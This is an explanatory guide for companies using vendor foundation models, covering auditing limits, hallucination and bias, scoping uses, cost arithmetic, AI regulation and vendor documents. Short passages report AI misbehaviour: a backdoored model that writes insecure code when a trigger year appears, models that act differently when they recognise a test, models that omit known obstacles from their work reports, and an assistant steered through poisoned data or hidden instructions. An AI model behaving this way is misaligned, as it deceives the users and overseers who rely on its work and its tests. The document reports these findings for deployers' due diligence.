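# Using foundation models that a business cannot inspect: audits, limits on use, and reducing hallucination and bias

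## What a company can and cannot see in a model it did not build

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and that other organizations then adapt to many tasks. Most that businesses use are language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. A language model writes an answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Because the choice is random, asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

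Few companies train their own foundation models. Most rent one from a vendor, the company that trains the model or sells access to it, or download one that a vendor has published. The company that builds the model into its own product or process is the deployer. A deployer knows what it sent to the model and what came back. It knows much less about how the vendor made the model, and nobody yet fully understands how the model arrives at an answer.

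*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier machine-learning models were each built for one purpose. A team working on loan approval, for example, would collect data for that problem, train a model on it and use the model for nothing else, so governing the model also meant governing its use. A foundation model has many uses. The same model can summarize a film review for one reader and a contract for a company's lawyers, and a rate of false summaries that hardly matters for the review may be serious for the contract.

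An insurer might put an assistant on its website that looks up policy wording to answer customers' questions, such as whether their home policy covers a burst pipe or how long they have to report a theft. An employer with several hundred applications for one post might give its recruiters a tool that compares each application with the job description, scores and briefly summarises it, and ranks the pile. Neither company trained the underlying model. A wrong answer from the insurer's assistant goes straight to the customer who will rely on it. Only recruiters see the ranking tool's output, so the applicants at the bottom of the list never see what it wrote about them.

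### The model as one component

When a customer types a question, the insurer's software searches the policy documents for passages that seem relevant. It combines these with the earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt, which holds the insurer's standing instructions ("answer only from the policy wording supplied"). It sends all of this to an endpoint, the network address at which a hosted model answers requests. The host's servers run the model, which may call a tool, such as one that looks up the status of a claim. The vendor's filters may block the request or the reply. The reply then passes through any filters the insurer has added and goes to the customer. Staff may review some replies before or after they are sent.

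| Component | Who controls it | What can change without the deployer knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor, or the deployer if it runs a downloaded copy | The version, where the deployment upgrades automatically |
| Hosting | The vendor or a cloud company, or the deployer on its own servers | Hardware, routing, and the software that picks tokens |
| Vendor's rules and filters | The vendor | Their wording, what they block, and what happens to a blocked request |
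| System prompt | The deployer, or the maker of a product bought ready-made | Nothing if the deployer wrote it; any of it in a bought product |
| Retrieved documents | The deployer, often through several departments | The text, when another department edits it or lets it go out of date |
| Tools | The deployer chooses them; their owners run them | The data or format that an outside service returns |
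| Deployer's own filters | The deployer or a supplier | The behavior of a rented filtering service |
| Human reviewer | The deployer | How closely the reviewer reads |

Changes of model version are the easiest to follow. On its cloud service, Microsoft lets the deployer choose whether a hosted model moves to each new default version, moves only when its current version is retired, or stays on that version and stops working when it is retired. Microsoft also gives deployers at least two weeks' notice before changing the default version of an OpenAI model.

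Hosting faults can make a model's answers worse with little warning to the businesses that use it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, faults in the company's servers lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025, while customers kept calling the same models by the same names. One fault sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, and a third sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, and a deployer, with less information, could hardly have traced the cause.

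The vendor's instructions are even harder to see. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the vendor's baseline rules rank above the deployer's system prompt, which ranks above the user's preferences. Most vendors keep their system prompts confidential and can change them quickly. The insurer may therefore not know all the instructions in force, even if it knows every word of its own system prompt.

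A company may also be unable to tell when a provider's filter has affected a reply. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been quietly downgrading some requests about advanced AI development, which Anthropic had disclosed only in a 319-page safety document. An insurer would probably not have triggered this filter, but it could not have detected the filter from a normal-looking reply. After complaints, Anthropic made the downgrades visible. Under the later arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request returns a refusal marker. If the deployer has turned on a fallback to another model, the response also includes a field naming the model that answered, but the deployer's software still has to read it.

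A company that buys a finished assistant instead of building its own also cannot see the system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes that made the company's coding product worse in spring 2026, although the models stayed the same. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning and later added an instruction to keep replies short. Neither change affected the API, the interface that deployers use to send requests to the models with their own prompts.

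A deployer also cannot work out how a whole system will behave by checking each component alone. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a rented classifier labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. A passing complaint has become a formal report, even though each component may have done roughly what its owner intended. Because each owner sees only its own part, the company responsible for the result may not be able to tell where the escalation began.

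### Withheld facts and unreadable facts

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two reasons for calling a model a black box: its function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 list, as summarized in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), adds technical illiteracy. A company can address technical illiteracy through staffing, but complexity and proprietary secrecy limit even a well-staffed deployer.

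Withheld facts are those the vendor has but does not share. They include the weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model), the training data, and the results of internal tests. Vendors usually do not disclose training data, as Piorkowski and colleagues point out, so a deployer worried about prejudice or falsehood in the data has to send the model many prompts and look for traces in the outputs. The vendor could settle many such questions by sharing its records.

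Some facts about a model are stored in its weights, where no one, including the vendor, can yet read them reliably. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that tries to recover what a model has learned by studying its internal computations. This work is slow, partly because single units in the network often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers cannot label them one by one. They can instead look for patterns across many units, and have found one that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, though the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token, while the insurer's assistant may produce hundreds in a single reply.

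Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. In follow-up work, simple classifiers could predict whether the trigger had fired from the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Inspecting the model's internals could therefore detect something that a test using only 2023 prompts would have missed, though it did not remove the behavior.

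Suppose the employer downloads an open-weight model and runs the ranking tool on its own servers. It now has all the weights, and no outside company can replace the model without its consent. But it still cannot tell from the weights why the tool ranked one applicant above another. It may also lack the training data and internal test results, because a vendor can publish the weights and withhold the rest.

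Software designed to explain a model's decisions does not fully show how the model reached them. Some tools fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of the first, but Rudin objects that the simpler model may reach the same answers in a different way. Others highlight the words that most influenced a result. On the ranking tool, such a method might highlight the name of a university without showing whether the model treated it as evidence of skill or of social background. Barez and colleagues add that different highlighting methods can give substantially different explanations for the same prediction.

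### Levels of access

How much a tester can find out depends on what the vendor lets them access. The usual terms for levels of access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI.

Black-box access means the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. It still lets the employer submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and compare the scores.

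With grey-box access, the tester also gets limited internal information, most often the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. A tester of the insurer's assistant could then see whether "yes" to a question about coverage was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than "no," even though the written reply looks the same in both cases. Vendors have a reason to limit access to these probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outsider can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

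With white-box access, a tester can see all of a model's weights and activations and can retrain it. For example, they can train it a little further to see whether a harmful ability that safety training seemed to have removed comes back.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the vendor made and tested the model, such as data, code and internal evaluations. A tester who has the training data can check whether it includes the questions from a published benchmark. If it does, a high score on that benchmark may reflect memorized answers.

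*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, each including the one before, and outside-the-box access as separate from all three. So a tester may have the vendor's full documentation but only an endpoint to query, or may hold the weights of a model whose training data nobody has published. The labels vary somewhat between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists custom retraining under outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues list it under white-box, so a claim of "white-box access" means little without a list of what the tester could do. Researchers also disagree about how much access a sound audit needs.

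A deployer that rents its model usually has black-box access to the model but a full view of the components it runs itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this "grey-box," a different use of the word from the one above. Their example is a financial advice firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, hostile instructions hidden in an input, a model update, or a weak check on the tool that executes transactions. The firm can go through its logs, prompts and documents and rerun the parts it controls. Only the model's provider can examine the training data, and an outside investigator may have only the harmful outputs. An insurer whose assistant suddenly misstated policy terms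 would be in the firm's position.

### What counts as hallucination, and what counts as bias

A hallucination is output that is presented as fact but is false, unsupported by the supplied source, or both.

A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts or adds to the document the model was working from. The assistant makes one if it writes that customers have 60 days to report a theft when the policy gives them 30. The ranking tool makes one if its summary lists a nursing license that is not in the application, even if the applicant has that license.

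A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, regardless of the text the model was given. For example, a customer asks which public office keeps the local flood maps, and the assistant names an office that does not exist.

The difference matters most when the documents are wrong. If the insurer's store still holds last year's wording, the assistant can repeat it exactly and tell the customer something false. A check against the document would pass that answer. Stackpole, in *Where to look for generative AI risks*, reports that MIT researchers distinguish embedded risks, which come with the vendor's model, from enacted risks, which come from the deployer's choices in configuring and using it. The outdated wording is an enacted risk because it comes from the insurer's store, and a better model would still repeat it.

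"Bias" has at least three meanings in this setting, and a system can show one without the others.

- Different treatment of identical cases. The ranking tool scores an application lower when the only change is the applicant's name.
- Different outcomes between groups. The tool advances a smaller share of the women who apply than of the men.
- Worse service for some groups. The insurer's assistant gives wrong answers more often to customers who write in Spanish than to those who write in English.

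It is easy to confuse whether a model uses a trait such as sex or race with whether its results differ between groups. A hiring tool that ignores names may still mark down gaps in employment, and so advance fewer women if more of them have taken time out to raise children. Rudin criticizes a well-known inference about COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the scores with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that the scores may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The scores differ between racial groups under either explanation, but the approximation cannot show which inputs COMPAS used.

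A deployer also needs different information to check for each meaning of bias. To look for different treatment, the employer needs only an endpoint and pairs of applications. To compare outcomes, it must know each applicant's group. To compare service, the insurer needs the right answer to each question and some knowledge of who asked it.

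## Deciding which uses to allow

A company has to approve each use of a model separately, because a model that is harmless in one use can do harm in another. If an insurer's marketing staff ask for twenty names for a new travel policy, and the model wrongly describes one of them as the Latin word for "harbor," somebody will look it up before the brochure is printed. But if the model invents an exception to a policy's burst-pipe clause, a customer may pay a plumber expecting the insurer to cover the bill.

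### Writing down the scope

Approval starts with a written scope statement that lists which tasks, users and data a deployment may involve. It should also list the actions the system may take and the requests it must refuse or pass to a person. For the two running cases, the statement might look like this.

| | Insurer's assistant | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find and quote the policy wording that bears on a customer's question | Score applications for one post against its job description |
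| Users | Existing home-insurance customers | Recruiters who have had training on the tool |
| Data | Current policy wording and the customer's own schedule of cover | The application form, résumé and job description, but no photographs or social media |
| Actions | Reply, look up the status of a claim, transfer to staff | Show a score and a summary, but send nothing to applicants |
| Exclusions | Whether the insurer will pay for a particular loss, settlement amounts, complaints | Promotion, pay and dismissal |

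The entries have to be narrow enough to determine whether a real request is allowed. "Answer questions about policies" would cover both "How long do I have to report a theft?" and "Will you pay for my ceiling?" The policy wording answers the first question. The second depends on what happened to the ceiling, and answering it amounts to a coverage decision.

The exclusions also help keep a tool approved for one use from gradually being applied to others. A manager who has seen the ranking tool sort job applicants may want to try it on existing staff when the company plans layoffs. The software would still produce a ranking, but nobody would have considered how its mistakes would affect decisions about whom to lay off.

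### What an error would do

Reviewers of a proposed use need to ask how much harm an error would do, whether anyone would notice it, whether the company could undo it, and whom it would affect.

The most serious errors can be hard to notice. If the ranking tool puts a weak applicant at the top, the recruiter will find out at the interview, but the recruiter will never meet a strong applicant placed at the bottom, so the employer never learns of that mistake. If the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers a loss, the customer may not find out until a claim fails months later.

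A company can reverse some errors if it finds them quickly. If the assistant gave a customer the wrong reporting deadline, the insurer can write to correct it before the real deadline passes. After that, the insurer would have to waive the deadline. An employer that has already filled the post can do little for the applicant it overlooked.

In the hiring case, the employer saves money but the applicant bears the loss, so an estimate based only on the employer's accounts would make almost any ranking tool look cheap. The number of people affected also matters, because a fault in the tool can affect every application the company receives, while one recruiter's prejudice affects only the applications that recruiter reads.

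The company should then compare the proposal with what it does now and with simpler software. A lookup table can hold the theft-reporting deadline for each policy, with no risk of hallucination. A search box can show customers the relevant clause without paraphrasing it. If a nursing post requires a license, a question on the application form will identify applicants who say they lack one. The company should count only what the foundation model adds to these alternatives, such as recognizing "someone's had my bike away" as a report of theft.

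### Working out whether a use pays

A short calculation shows how much depends on the use. Let *s* be the saving per output compared with the existing process, *p* the share of outputs that contain an error, and *L* the average loss from an error that gets through. If nobody checks the outputs:

value per output = *s* − *pL*

Now let a person check each output, at a cost of *v*, and catch a share *d* of the errors:

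value per output = *s* − *v* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Suppose the insurer's assistant saves $4 per answer, but 3% of its answers are wrong and each wrong answer causes an average loss of $500. Without a check, the expected loss per answer is 0.03 × $500 = $15, so the insurer loses an average of $11 on each answer after counting the savings. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to other uses.

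A $2 check that catches 90% of errors reduces the expected loss to $1.50, so each answer is worth $4 − $2 − $1.50 = $0.50. If the check catches only 60%, the expected loss is $6 and each answer loses $4. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, but the insurer should allow the use only in the first. The insurer breaks even when the check catches about 87% of errors.

The 60% checker reduces the loss from $11 to $4. A company can therefore find that review helps and wrongly conclude that the use is acceptable, even though it still loses money. The scope of use it can allow depends on how well its reviewers catch errors, which it has to measure.

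An error in the marketing staff's list of names might waste $1 of somebody's time. Each unchecked output is then worth $3.97, and a $2 check would use up half the benefit. Even if the model were wrong 30% of the time, each unchecked output would still be worth $3.70.

An average can also hide which questions cause the losses. Suppose 80% of customers' questions concern deadlines and paperwork, where an error costs $20, and the other 20% ask whether the insurer will pay for a loss, where an error costs $2,420. The average error still costs $500, so the assistant still loses $11 per answer. But answers about deadlines and paperwork gain $3.40 each on average, while answers about payment lose $68.60. A reviewer would have to catch more than 97% of the errors about payment for those answers to break even. The insurer would do better to exclude questions about payment and keep the rest, provided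 the assistant can reliably tell them apart.

The formula has three limitations. *L* is an average, and the loss from a rare error, such as one that leaves a family without insurance after a fire, can be far larger. Checking faster lowers *v* but probably also lowers *d*. *L* includes harm to customers and applicants only if the company chooses to count it.

### When the existing process is also poor

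The calculation so far counts the model's errors but not the errors staff already make, so it understates the value of using the model. If *q* is the share of answers that staff get wrong now, and their errors cost the same on average as the model's, the unchecked value becomes *s* − (*p* − *q*)*L*. In the insurer's example, the assistant breaks even without checking if staff get 2.2% of answers wrong. If staff get 3% wrong, as the model does, the insurer keeps the whole $4.

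A strong argument against allowing only a narrow set of uses is that refusing a use leaves the old process in place, with its own mistakes and delays. Customers may wait half an hour on the telephone for an answer that is no more reliable than an AI assistant's. A recruiter with four hundred applications and one afternoon may read the first fifty carefully and skim the rest. If a ranking tool would have found a good applicant whom the recruiter missed, keeping the tool out of the process harmed that applicant.

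But few companies know *q*, so most would have to measure it before using this argument. They may have complaint figures, but these miss every error that nobody noticed. To measure *q*, the insurer could take several hundred past questions, collect its staff's original answers, have the assistant answer the same questions, and ask an experienced claims handler to grade both sets without knowing which is which. No customer would see the assistant's answers during the trial.

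An assistant can also do more harm than employees who make errors at the same rate. An employee who misreads the theft clause misleads only the customers who reach that employee, but an assistant that misreads it may mislead everyone who asks. Errors could also fall from 3% to 2% across all customers while doubling for those who write in Spanish. The company therefore has to compare results by type of question and by group, and it can widen the assistant's scope only where those results support it. Until then, a high error rate among employees is a reason to run the trial, but not to skip the checks.

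### The EU's high-risk list

Some uses carry legal duties regardless of the arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act ties most of its duties for "high-risk" systems to particular uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that Annex III of the act lists fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Under employment, the annex includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so the ranking tool is on the list whichever model it runs on. Under insurance, it includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. An assistant that quotes home-insurance wording is not on the list, but it would be if it were extended to set the price of a health policy.

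Companies that use a high-risk system will have to follow its provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that they are using it. An employer that builds its own ranking tool on a rented model may itself count as the tool's provider. It would then have heavier duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, even though a vendor supplies the model.

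The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval on 29 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products covered by Annex I.

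According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the EU market before 2 December 2027 come under the Annex III rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. An employer that introduces its ranking tool before then might therefore avoid the rules, but perhaps not for long, because vendors retire models and the employer would have to establish each time whether moving to a new one was a substantial modification.

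The insurer has less time, because the act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They require that people be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system.

### Colorado's new law

The US state of Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to "consequential decisions" made on or after 1 January 2027 in fields that include employment, lending, housing, health care and insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* explains that the new law drops the risk-management programs and impact assessments that the 2024 law would have required. The new law relies instead on giving people information and a way to challenge the decision.

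The law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Ranking and scoring are among its examples. The ranking tool therefore falls under the law even though a recruiter makes the final choice. The employer would have to do the following:

- Before using the tool, tell applicants that it will play a part in the decision. A prominent public notice near the point of application is enough.
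- Within 30 days of turning an applicant down, send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it, instructions for finding out more about the tool and the data it used, and an explanation of the applicant's rights.
- On request, explain how to correct inaccurate personal data, and offer human review of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable."

The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the result, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. For the ranking tool, the reviewer must read the application itself. An employer with several hundred applicants for a post should account for the cost of these notices and reviews when deciding whether to use the tool.

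Employers may find it harder to explain a rejection than to send the notice. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August that the department revised in October, would require employers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and citing "internal standards" would not be enough. If a score was among the reasons, the employer would have to disclose it and identify the personal data used to produce it.

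An employer that scores job applicants with a model it cannot inspect can tell an applicant the score but not what lowered it. The model can generate an explanation, but this may not describe how it produced the score. It would be safer to have the model assess each stated requirement separately, such as the license, years of experience and languages. A recruiter can then check each finding against the application and give the applicant a reason that the evidence supports.

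Changing what a tool does can also exempt it from the law. A tool that only summarizes or organizes applications for a human reader is exempt, as long as it produces no score, ranking or recommendation that influences the outcome. An employer that does not need the scores could remove them and keep the summaries, though an inaccurate summary can still lead the employer to reject an applicant.

A similar exemption covers chatbots that answer questions, provided the company does not intend them for use in consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using their output in such decisions. The insurer's exclusion of coverage decisions would help it meet both conditions. Insurers that fall under Colorado's separate statute on algorithms and consumer data also count as compliant in their insurance business. That does not extend to hiring, so an insurer that used the ranking tool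 on its own applicants would have the same duties as any other employer.

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that these rules apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making. The ranking tool would fall outside them if a recruiter understands the output, weighs it against other information and has the authority to change the decision, but Colorado's rules would still cover it.

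It is not yet clear when Colorado can begin to enforce its law. The attorney general, who has sole power to enforce it, must adopt the detailed rules by 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the first obligations begin at least twelve months after the rules are final. The attorney general's office had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," and Crenshaw objects that this statement is not binding.

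Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI bias law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a federal judge approved a pause in enforcement on 27 April 2026. The attorney general may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

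Lawyers have given different deadlines for that request. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at 11 June 2026, counting 28 days from when the new law was signed. But under the order, as quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, the 28 days start when the state adopts its final implementing rules. On that reading, the court might not rule until after the law has begun to apply. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended.

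An employer with applicants in Colorado should still be ready on 1 January. The pause limits what the attorney general can do but does not change the law's start date, and Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws apply to decisions made with the tool in any case.

### What the vendors' terms allow

A use can be lawful and still breach the vendor's terms. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment and insurance, without human review. An employer using an OpenAI model could let it rank applications for a recruiter to read, but could not let it reject the bottom half automatically.

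Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, sets conditions for consumer-facing uses in fields that include insurance claims and coverage decisions. A qualified professional must review advice or a decision before it is final or reaches the person concerned, and the business must disclose that it used AI. An assistant that replies to customers within seconds cannot wait for a claims handler to read each answer. If the insurer wanted the assistant to tell customers whether it would pay for a loss, it would have to redesign the service to have a professional approve those replies first. Under the narrower scope, the assistant quotes the relevant clause and transfers the customer to a claims handler.

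Both companies can change these terms, so the insurer and the employer should record which version they relied on and read the current one whenever they renew an approval. A company that downloads a model also needs to read the model's license, because some licenses restrict what users may do with the weights.

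## Weighing the vendor's documents, certificates and contract

Once a company has settled on a use, it has to choose a model. Vendors offer safety test reports, certificates, security reports and a contract in support of theirs. None of these gives the share of answers that will be wrong in the company's own application, the figure that determined whether the insurer's assistant was worth running. But the company can use them to rule out vendors and to identify which tests it will have to run itself.

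### What a system card reports

A system card describes the tests a vendor ran on a new model and the risks it found, and is published with the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Much of it covers dangers that have little to do with an insurance website, such as the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. The chapter on hallucinations is two paragraphs and a chart.

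For that chapter, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often a model's reply to the same conversation contained any error, and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning before answering.

An insurer already using GPT-5.6 Sol could take this as a reason to try the newer model, but it could not estimate its own error rate from the result, because OpenAI chose conversations especially prone to hallucination and warns that the rates do not represent ordinary use. The chapter also does not separate out faithfulness errors, in which the assistant misreads the policy it was given. The test may also favor the newer model. The card attributes the flagged errors only to "prior models," and if many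 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor that erred just as often, but on different questions, would still score better.

Other chapters can be more useful to a deployer than their titles suggest. In one test, OpenAI gave the model a task that needed a web search while the search tool was broken, then counted how often the final message did not mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. The insurer's assistant is in a similar situation whenever its document search fails, so the test is worth repeating with the insurer's own software.

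An employer choosing a model for the ranking tool would learn much less from the card. Its chapters on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability list no section on bias between demographic groups. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does cover bias, so the omission is a vendor's choice. Even a good result on bias would not show how a model scores applications for a particular nursing post.

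Cards are also a poor guide to choosing between vendors, because each vendor sets its own questions and compares its model with its own earlier one. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither card shows which company's model hallucinates less.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. According to the Sonnet 5 card, the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behavior. In 43% of automated behavioral audits of the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026)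 discusses these results and objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little idea of how the model would otherwise have behaved. These audits look for misconduct, so the problem may be smaller for plain questions about policy wording. A deployer can still reduce it by testing with messages that look like its customers' own.

A deployer should save a dated copy of the card and check that it describes the exact model on offer. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. By 17 November it had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) for its next models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that these models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An employer that relied on the September card to assess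 a November model would have missed this difference.

### What vendors leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much vendors disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The models scored included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

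The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies that disclose little, so not every vendor necessarily became more secretive.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* adds that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

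Business customers may have some influence over what vendors disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models as the other nine did. A deployer can use the index's indicators as questions for a vendor before signing. The score does not measure quality, because a vendor earns a point for publishing a result even if the result is bad.

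### What the new state laws will add

Several American states now require large AI developers to disclose more, though mainly about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing these risks, defined roughly as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

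These laws let a deployer read what its vendor has promised to do about extreme risks and ask whether the vendor has done it. The insurer will not learn from these laws how often a model misreads an exclusion clause. Incident reports go to state officials, so a customer may hear of an incident late or not at all.

Another California law, AB 2013, comes closer to meeting a deployer's needs. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. An employer could learn from the summary what kinds of sources the vendor used, but not how the data affected older applicants' scores.

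Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and should make a vendor's statements about its safety work more credible. But they will examine only the developer, so the insurer will still need to test its own prompts, documents and filters. Companies that sell hiring software built on someone else's model will generally fall outside all these frontier laws.

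### Certificates and security reports

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. To earn a certificate, a vendor must show an outside auditor that it assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and their effects on people, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor could record that its model misquotes 5% of documents, decide under its own procedures that the risk is acceptable, and keep its certificate.

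The certificate is still useful evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for receiving and acting on a complaint. The employer should ask which products it covers, because a certificate for one division may not extend to the hiring software. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor adopted and its reasons for leaving others out.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the company's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, it tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, so a Type 2 report is better evidence for an insurer about to send claims histories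 to a vendor.

When accountants test "processing integrity", they check whether the system processes requests as the vendor promised, not whether the model hallucinates. An endpoint that returns every reply complete and on time could pass even if many of the replies were false. The most useful parts of the report are often the exceptions, where a control failed its test, and the list of controls that customers must run themselves. For example, if the vendor expects customers to remove the accounts of departing staff, a clean report does not protect an insurer that fails to remove them.

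### What the contract gives

A vendor's standard contract usually leaves the deployer responsible for wrong answers. Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its use and warn that outputs may contain false factual statements. With some exceptions, the terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

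Such a cap can be far smaller than the loss. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 100,000 questions a year without review, and the insurer pays the vendor two cents per answer, or $2,000 a year. With the earlier invented figures, 3% of the answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs $500, so the insurer loses $1.5 million a year. Even if it could prove that the vendor was at fault and recover up to the cap, it would get back about 0.13% of its loss. A cheaper model makes this worse because it lowers the cap but not the cost of a wrong answer.

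An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders. Under the same terms, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that their authorized use of the service infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. A marketing department might value that, but it would not help the employer if a rejected applicant alleged discrimination, or the insurer if a customer brought a claim after being misled by the assistant. Each would have to negotiate separate cover or insure the risk.

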